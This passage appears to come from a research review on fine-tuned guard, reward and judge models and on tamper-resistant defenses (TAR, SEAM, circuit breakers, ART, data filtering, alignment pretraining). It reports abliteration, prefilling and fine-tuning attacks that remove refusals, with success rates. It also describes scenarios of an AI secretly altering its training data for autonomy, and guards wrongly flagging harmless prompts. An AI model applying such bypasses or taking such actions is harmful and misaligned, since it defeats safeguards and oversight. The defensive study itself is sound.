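Training the model to write its verdict as a word, instead of using a classification head, changed accuracy on Aegis by less than a point with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Training it to add a reason after the verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points with LoRA and 1.3 points with full fine-tuning, which left the two methods with equal accuracy. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can improve accuracy only through its effect on the weights during training.

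Ministral 3 8B had written the reasons after seeing each prompt and its correct label. To find out what made the reasons useful, Alderete and colleagues retrained the LoRA decoder with substitutes for them. The table gives percentages.

| Text after the verdict in training | Accuracy on Aegis | OR-Bench, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2 | 58.1 |
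| The reason for another prompt, any label | 80.3 | 44.3 |
| The reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1 | 40.7 |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7 | 29.1 |

Extra length alone did not improve accuracy. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which it provided no further training signal. Training on reasons from other prompts preserved 42 or 60 percent of the gain, so only part of the benefit depends on explaining the prompt at hand. The researchers suggest that a low-rank update may depend more than full fine-tuning on a training signal that continues to the end, but they tested the substitutes only with LoRA.

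Some of the 4-point gain may also come from the learning rate. The gain shrinks to 2.3 points when measured against the word-only decoder trained at half the rate, and nobody retrained the version with reasons at that rate.

### Outside the training data

On Aegis, all eight trained versions scored at least as well as Ministral's written verdicts. On WildJailbreak, all eight scored lower than Ministral, with 54.5 to 69.6 percent compared with its 73.2 to 77.9 percent, depending on how it gave its answer. On OR-Bench, they flagged 27 to 66 percent of the harmless prompts, while Ministral flagged 2.0 to 2.6 percent. In its written verdicts, Ministral also flagged 94.7 percent of a separate set of toxic prompts, so leniency alone doesn't explain its low rate on the harmless ones. The results on ToxicChat were mixed.

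Raising the threshold for calling a prompt unsafe would not be enough to correct the trained models' over-flagging, at least on unfamiliar material, because they score some harmless prompts higher than toxic ones. Alderete and colleagues tested this on the models with a head by computing the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, which does not depend on the threshold. On OR-Bench, this probability was 0.99 for Ministral and between 0.65 and 0.92 for the trained models. With thresholds set to catch as many toxic prompts as Ministral did, the trained models still flagged 30 to 87 percent of the harmless ones.

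LoRA and full fine-tuning both had this weakness, so the choice between them does not explain it. Full fine-tuning did better outside the training data in the pairs without a reason, but those runs used the original learning rates. The share of harmless prompts flagged also varied between runs of the same setup, with standard deviations of 9 to 20 points.

The output format mattered more. Adding a reason to the output raised the decoder's WildJailbreak accuracy by 11 to 13 points with both training methods. Comparisons between heads and written verdicts are less reliable on this test, because the models that wrote their verdicts received only the first 128 tokens of a prompt, while the others received 256. 81 percent of the harmful jailbreak prompts were longer than 128 tokens.

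The effect of model size remains unknown. Ministral is about 20 times larger than the trained models, but it also belongs to another family, had no training on Aegis, and may have seen the test prompts in pretraining. Any of these differences could explain its advantage. The small models scored at chance on Aegis before training, so fine-tuning did not destroy a skill they already had. Fine-tuning Ministral on the same data would show whether narrow training also makes a larger model flag harmless prompts.

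Writing the Aegis test prompts in capitals lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 8 to 23 points, showing how much they relied on the form of their training data. The two versions with reasons lost the least accuracy.

### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

A company may fine-tune a guard model for its own field, such as medicine or law. Harmless training data can damage a guard model, just as it can damage a chat model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three guards on 2,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, using rank-8 adapters on all attention and MLP matrices. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for phrases of refusal or compliance.

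They also measured how well the guard's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts. If $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ are the average activations for the two groups, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_b$ measure the spread within each, the separation score is

$$\frac{\|\mu_h-\mu_b\|}{\sigma_h+\sigma_b}$$

Two groups whose averages lie 10 apart, each with a spread of 5, score 1.

| Guard | Refusal before (%) | Refusal after (%) | Unclear output after (%) | Separation before | Separation after |
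|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85 | 0 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35 | 5 | 90 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 5 | 15 | 75 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The researchers propose a specialization hypothesis to explain Granite Guardian's collapse. Because a guard model is trained for a single task, its training may concentrate the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts in a few directions. That would make classification efficient, but an update that disturbed those directions would destroy the whole distinction. A general chat model would spread the distinction across more directions and lose less of it. As evidence, they cite the 85-point fall in Granite Guardian's refusal rate, compared with about 55 points in earlier work on chat models. They also calculate that 77 percent of the change in Granite Guardian's activations lay within 32 directions chosen to capture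 safety.

No single mechanism explains the results for the other two guards. WildGuard lost most of its refusals, yet its separation score rose slightly because the spread within each group shrank even more than the distance between the two averages, which fell from 11.0 to 7.9. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues conclude that WildGuard fails in the step from internal representation to decision. This resembles the loss of refusal in chat models, which *DataShield* (2026) also attributes to greater compliance rather than a lost ability to recognize harm. LlamaGuard's separation score fell, yet it refused more often.

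The hypothesis also lacks a direct test. The researchers infer from how badly Granite Guardian failed that its safety representation was concentrated, but it was also the smallest of the three models, which might explain the failure instead. Its separation score of exactly zero is surprising after fewer than 200 updates to a low-rank adapter. A numerical fault that set all the model's activations to zero could produce the same result.

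Refusal is an awkward measure for a guard model, which normally outputs a label. Before any fine-tuning, the phrase search classified 90 percent of LlamaGuard's outputs as unclear, so it probably missed many correct verdicts. With only 20 prompts, LlamaGuard's rise from 5 to 15 percent is a difference of two prompts. The larger drops are harder to dismiss, and they show that a small adapter can disrupt a guard. Without fully fine-tuned versions for comparison, it is unclear whether the adapter's low rank reduced or increased the damage.

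As a remedy, the researchers added a training penalty for moving activations along the safety directions. Granite Guardian then refused 75 percent of the prompts, WildGuard 20 percent and LlamaGuard 25 percent.

### Reward models on unfamiliar material

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training minimizes

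$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, it is 1.31. The loss depends only on the ranking and the margin, so any feature that happens to go with preferred answers can lower it.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested what reward models learn. They trained LLaMA-30B with LoRA to choose the answer that better follows an instruction, then tested it in 69 cases where the test material differed from the training material. After training on Python problems, the model chose correctly on 84 percent of questions about US history. But after training on ordinary instructions, it preferred disobedient answers when the prompt included an offer of $100 for disobeying. Across all the tests, its choices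 matched the correct answer 66 percent of the time and the answer that was more predictable to the original model 70 percent of the time. It seems to have learned partly to recognize text like that found on the internet.

The researchers collected the 15 hardest changes between training and test material into a benchmark. When training and test material matched, LoRA reached 94 percent accuracy, the highest of any method. On unfamiliar material, the researchers measured how much each method improved on choosing the more predictable answer, using a scale where training on the test material itself would score 48. LoRA scored 4, and a simpler method, Mass Mean Shift, scored 12. Mass Mean Shift doesn't change the weights. It scores answers along the direction between the average activations for good and bad answers, which is found in much the same way as a refusal direction. It was still near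 or below chance on 6 of the 15 changes. The researchers did not include a fully fine-tuned model for comparison.

Yang and colleagues tested a stricter limit, training only the new layer that produces the score and freezing the rest of the model. They compared this frozen model with one that also had rank-32 adapters, both built on the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out pairs from the training collection and on two outside tests, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

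| Training pairs | Method | Training collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | LoRA | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | LoRA | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | LoRA | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model did better than the model trained with adapters on HHH-Alignment and equally well on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the new layer, which starts with random weights and, early in training, can pass back errors that distort useful features in the rest of the model. With more data, the adapters had enough good examples to make up for this, and the frozen model did worse on every test.

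The researchers' own method protected those features better than freezing did. It trains the adapters while requiring the model to keep predicting the text of preferred answers. With 8,000 pairs, it scored 69.0, 71.9 and 69.8 percent on the three tests. It also reduced over-optimization. When a 7-billion-weight version selected the best of many answers, the quality of the selected answers, as scored by a stronger reward model, kept rising as the number of candidates grew. When the ordinary reward model made the selection, quality eventually stalled or fell.

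### Judges that became narrow classifiers

By 2024, several groups had fine-tuned open models as judges and reported accuracy close to that of GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tried four of these judges on each other's tests. JudgeLM, trained to compare two answers, agreed with the reference verdict on 82 percent of its own test, close to GPT-4's 84 percent. When JudgeLM had to grade single answers, its grades correlated at only 0.40 with the reference grades, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.

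Fluency and detail also misled the fine-tuned judges. On four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer was more fluent or detailed, every fine-tuned judge scored below 50 percent, the level of guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64 and 77 percent. Changing the instructions to ask about a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, made little difference to the fine-tuned judges' results, which suggests that they had stopped following instructions.

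Huang, Qu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. To test this, they trained two versions of a 7-billion-weight chat model on the JudgeLM data, one that wrote its verdict and one that used a classification head. Both scored 82 percent. DeBERTa, an encoder about one-twentieth the size, scored 81 percent. On a grading task, the three models' grades correlated with each other at 0.95 or more, but with GPT-4's at only 0.63. The training data evidently shaped their verdicts more than size or output format did. DeBERTa fell well behind on one of the four datasets, possibly because many texts in that dataset were too long to fit in its input.

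### How trained judges age

A judge can become less accurate even if its weights stay the same, because the models it evaluates change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to pick the correct answer from a pair of answers to a hard math problem. Some judges learned from the answers of older, weaker models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and others from the answers of newer models, which solved 42 to 50 percent.

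Judges trained on the older answers did worse on the newer ones with all three models and all three training methods. The newer answers might be harder to judge, so the researchers also trained judges on newer answers and gave both groups the same test. The updated judges did better in every case, by up to 7.6 points, so outdated training data accounts for at least part of the drop.

Judges trained on newer answers were about as accurate on older answers as judges trained on the older answers, and sometimes more accurate. A developer can also update an old judge instead of training a new one from scratch. For two of the three models, continuing to train the old judge on newer answers brought it close to the accuracy of a judge trained only on newer answers.

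Nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions, and the largest model's accuracy usually dropped the most. Singh and colleagues found similar patterns on MMLU-Pro. A judge's score on familiar questions therefore overstates how well it will evaluate a new model on a new benchmark.

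## Wider changes: tamper-resistant training and alignment during pretraining

Much of the training described so far changed only a few directions, a few layers or the first words of an answer, and later training or a small edit often undid it. Developers have also tried two broader approaches, tamper-resistant training, which prepares a whole model for later attacks on its weights, and alignment during pretraining, which changes the text the model first learns from. In TamperBench, the tamper-resistant method TAR improved safety modestly but greatly reduced ability. How such methods work helps explain which attacks they can withstand.

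### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) for models whose weights anyone can download. They begin with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, which need not be durable. TAR then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 updates, as an attacker would.
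2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is, and compute the gradient that would make it safer.
3. Apply this gradient to the original model, not to the copy.
4. Train the original on ordinary text as well, with a penalty for changing its residual stream on that text.

With $\theta$ for the model's weights, the training minimizes

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

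where $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low if the model is still safe after an attack, $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is low if it keeps its other abilities, and the two constants set the balance. TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift of the weights and ignores how a change in the original would alter the attack itself. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.5, and the gradient at 2.5 gives a step of −0.1. TAR then lowers the original weight from 2.0 to 1.9.

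The choice of $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss on harmful text, the loss exploded during the first few updates of a simulated attack, but the attacker soon brought it back down. Rewarding high entropy, meaning predictions spread evenly over many tokens, eventually hindered the attack throughout.

The first test of TAR was to suppress hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the biology questions of WMDP, where guessing yields 25 percent, the original model scored 70.5 percent and the TAR model 28.1 percent. Across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model averaged 35.2 percent afterward, while models with four other safeguards averaged 61 to 66 percent. TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

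TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with TAR and 72.5 percent without it. In the knowledge tests, protection also varied when attacks used LoRA-like methods or learning rates not included in TAR's training, so it seems to depend on which attacks the training simulates.

Defenses tend to perform better in their developers' own tests than in later ones. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but the best methods withstood only several hundred updates in other researchers' tests.

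### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach with SEAM, which lets an attacker train the model but makes the training ruin it. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM adds their cosine similarity to the training loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{sd}} = \frac{\langle g_a, g_b\rangle}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

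SEAM minimizes this term to push the two gradients toward opposite directions, which makes their dot product negative. An attacker's update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on ordinary answers by about $-\eta\langle g_a,g_b\rangle$. If $g_a$ is (3, 4) and $g_b$ is (−4, −3), their dot product is −24, and an update with $\eta = 0.01$ raises the ordinary loss by about 0.24. He and colleagues used the same kind of product to explain how harmless examples can make harmful answers more likely.

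The loss has two other terms. One makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so an attacker needs more updates and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps it stable. Computing the cosine term would normally require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues instead shift the weights slightly and measure how the gradients change.

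The test of SEAM used Llama 2 7B and harmful examples from categories that SEAM's training had not covered. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. Under the strongest attack, the undefended model scored 77.5 and the SEAM model scored 0. The SEAM model's average on four general tests fell from 50.9 to 26.6 percent, which left the attacker with a nearly useless model. The undefended model still averaged 48.9 percent.

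The weakest attack with unfamiliar categories did less damage to the SEAM model, which scored 11.7 for harmfulness and 49.7 percent on the general measure. Wang and colleagues consider a model compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general score stays above 30 percent. The SEAM model narrowly met that criterion, although its harmfulness was well below the undefended model's 27.1. No attack in their main tests, which included LoRA, met the criterion. They leave open whether an attacker could optimize for a harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

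SEAM had little effect on legitimate use. Before any attack, the model scored within a point of the original on the general tests, and it learned ordinary tasks about as well.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, aimed at the internal states that produce harmful text, so that the defense would still work after an attacker had got past a refusal. They run harmful answers through the original model and the model in training, and compare the residual streams. If $h$ is the original vector and $h'$ the new one, the loss is

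$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the new vector is perpendicular to the original. A second loss keeps the new vectors close to the originals on ordinary text. When the trained model begins a harmful answer, its internal states no longer support the continuation, and the text tends to become incoherent. The method can take effect well after the first tokens, as can training a model to recover from a bad opening.

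The method uses a confined update despite its broad aim. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reproduced it with rank-16 adapters on every linear module in layers 0 to 20 and computed the loss only at layers 10 and 20. *HARC* (2026) used the same rank and the same two layers. It only partly reduced attack success on a Qwen model, even after trying another pair of layers.

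Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker adapters reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. The average rate over nine attacks and plain harmful requests fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, with almost no change in conversational ability. But fine-tuning easily removed this protection. When Tamirisa and colleagues put a circuit-breaker model through their five fine-tuning attacks, average attack success reached 84.8 percent, higher than for the ordinary chat model.

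### Attacking TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM might have the reverse weakness, because both prepare a model for further training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models with prefilling and abliteration. For abliteration, they removed the refusal direction from one layer's weights at a time, with no training. This raised attack success on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, from 2 to 73 percent for SEAM and from 5 to 26 percent for TAR. The table gives the rates in percent on all three benchmarks.

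| Benchmark | Defense | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
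| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

The abliteration figures come from a scoring rule that favors the attacker. Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model, varying the layer and strength of the edit, and counted an attack as successful if any version gave a harmful answer. A real attacker can also try many versions, but the figures don't show how well a typical edit works. A randomly chosen version raised SEAM's rate on BeaverTails only from 2 to 4 percent.

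An attacker can also choose edits in advance by trying them all on separate requests. Against SEAM, a single edit chosen this way succeeded on 58 percent of BeaverTails questions and 84 percent of AdvBench requests, so SEAM's weakness does not depend on the scoring. Against TAR, the chosen edit succeeded on just 6 percent of BeaverTails questions, hardly more than with no edit, and ten chosen edits reached 15 percent. Much of the rise in attack success against TAR on that benchmark therefore comes from the number of attempts.

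TAR's results are also less consistent. On HarmBench, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 29 percent of requests before any attack, four times the rate of the undefended model. For the full search, the paper reports both 33 and 77 percent on HarmBench, and both 62 and 68 percent on AdvBench. On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, abliteration raised TAR's rate on BeaverTails from 5 to 76 percent. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR against simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 updates, compared with 64 in the original work, so training against longer attacks might make it more resistant.

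Prefilling with one fixed, generic opening had a small effect on the Llama model with 8 billion weights. It worked better on some smaller models. For example, it raised attack success from 1 to 34 percent on a Qwen model with SEAM.

Both defenses made the model worse at ordinary tasks. MMLU accuracy was 68.0 percent for the original model, 63.0 percent with SEAM and 47.4 percent with TAR. The original model refused 0.1 percent of everyday instructions, while the defended models refused about 2.5 percent.

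SEAM's protection failed here because abliteration doesn't train the model on harmful answers. Such training degrades a SEAM model, since each update toward harmful answers also makes ordinary ones worse. When Kuo and colleagues abliterated the SEAM model with a single chosen edit, its MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The model still had the hazardous knowledge, and its refusals still depended on a direction that an attacker could find.

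Their edit was permanent, but an attacker can subtract the same direction while the model runs, without changing any weights. Trained behavior that resists removal by fine-tuning can therefore still be open to bypass, whereas circuit breakers resist bypass but not removal.

### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which extends TAR's idea to attacks that remove the refusal direction. During training, ART finds the layer where removing this direction makes harmful answers most likely. It removes the direction there, computes a weight update that makes harmful answers less likely in the edited model, and applies that update to the original weights. It also trains the unedited model to refuse.

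The table shows attack success rates in percent for the Llama model on BeaverTails, after fine-tuning on data that was one-tenth harmful and after abliteration.

| Defense | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART helped against abliteration but not against fine-tuning, so each kind of training mainly protected against the attack it simulated. Combining ART with TAR gave some protection against both, but each attack still succeeded on more than 40 percent of requests.

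The table also casts doubt on the earlier figures. Abliteration succeeds on 83 percent of requests for TAR here, but on 26 percent in the main experiment. A different judge scored the answers, which may explain much of the gap. SEAM hardly reduced the success of fine-tuning here, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported that it lowered the harmfulness score from 76.6 to 9.5 when a fifth of the data was harmful. The model, the safety data and the scoring all differed, so the comparison mainly shows that SEAM's protection does not carry over reliably to other setups.

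On the small Gemma model, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93 to 49 percent, but the model then refused 11 percent of everyday instructions, up from zero. DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random during training, resisted erasure much better on Llama 3 8B, but the test was different and nobody has compared the two methods directly.

### More text about well-behaved AI

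All these defenses start from a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the text about AI in a model's pretraining data. Ordinary pretraining data contains science fiction, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The researchers suspected that a model told to act as an AI assistant would draw on these descriptions.

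The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on the same data without most AI-related text. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the data. One model's added documents showed the AI behaving well, and the other's showed it behaving badly.

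The test consists of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI can either secretly alter its training data to gain autonomy or leave the data alone and raise its concerns with its operators. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the other scenarios tested generalization. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

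| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| AI-related text removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with more than 2 million example conversations followed by preference optimization. Under a system prompt that called the model helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with added text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of the matching scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model pretrained on ordinary data. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Bad examples in pretraining evidently do not always make the final model worse, perhaps because they give post-training specific behavior to correct.

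Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on 1.9 million harmless conversations about multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and each model largely kept its level of misalignment. They also used rank-32 adapters to train the models on the bad medical, financial and sports advice from research on emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently reduced the effect.

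The gain therefore lasted through a large amount of ordinary training, but training a small adapter on the right data overrode it. Neither test included an attempt to remove the model's refusals, so the experiment does not show whether alignment pretraining would help against harmful fine-tuning or abliteration.

The documents did not have to appear early in training either. In one comparison after post-training, the rate was 13.2 percent when they were spread throughout training and 15.2 percent when they appeared only in the last 1 percent. This weakens the idea that a tendency lasts because the model acquired it early. It also partly answers the objection that pretraining is expensive, because a developer could add such documents to an existing base model. Training each model from scratch cost about $35,000, and a frontier model costs far more.

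The models lost 2 to 4 points on average across seven general tests. With only one training run per mixture, Tice and colleagues could not tell how much of the loss was due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting over many steps, and models of this size cannot carry out the more sophisticated misbehavior the scenarios describe.

### The order of pretraining

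Pretraining may also influence how precise later fine-tuning is. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. For some models, the training examples were split evenly between the two tasks throughout. For others, 90% of the early examples came from one task, and the split gradually became even.

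The researchers then trained the models to refuse one task. Models that had been trained equally on both tasks also began to refuse the other one, while those with an uneven start mostly did not. Refusal training had built on the components the pretrained network already used for each task, so refusal spread when the tasks shared components. After an uneven start, disabling the second layer's attention cut accuracy on copying the first symbol to about 2 percent but left accuracy on the other task at 99 percent. After equal training, disabling it reduced accuracy on both tasks.

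This may explain why searches for refusal weights in large models find so much overlap with the weights behind ordinary abilities. However, only 22 of the 100 models with even practice learned both tasks well enough for the comparison, and copying symbols is far simpler than judging requests.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the data

Refusal training and its tamper-resistant versions leave dangerous knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning it. They listed terms linked to biological threats and flagged every document containing at least two. Their stronger filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining data. A weaker version used a trained classifier in the last phase of training to put back documents it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation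 needed to train the model.

They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered data and then fine-tuned them on text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models given circuit breakers or other safeguards after pretraining. Filtering did not reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

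An attacker can still supply the information that was filtered out of the training data. The filtered models could answer questions when the relevant information was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped against this, but no defense that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. Casper and colleagues add that thousands of fine-tuning updates may take minutes and cost only tens of dollars. An attacker's main difficulty might be finding suitable training text, but it is unclear how difficult that is.

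According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works for whole scientific or technical fields but does not build durable safeguards against simpler tendencies such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. Consistent with this, Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices far more by adding good examples than by removing text about AI. In areas such as computer security, the knowledge needed for attack and defense overlaps so much that a filter might remove both.

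Filtering that works for a model with 6.9 billion weights may not work for larger ones. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and note that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain such differences. Larger models also learn more from each document, so the few documents that get past a filter could have a greater effect. A developer would discover this only after an expensive training run, and might then have to start again.
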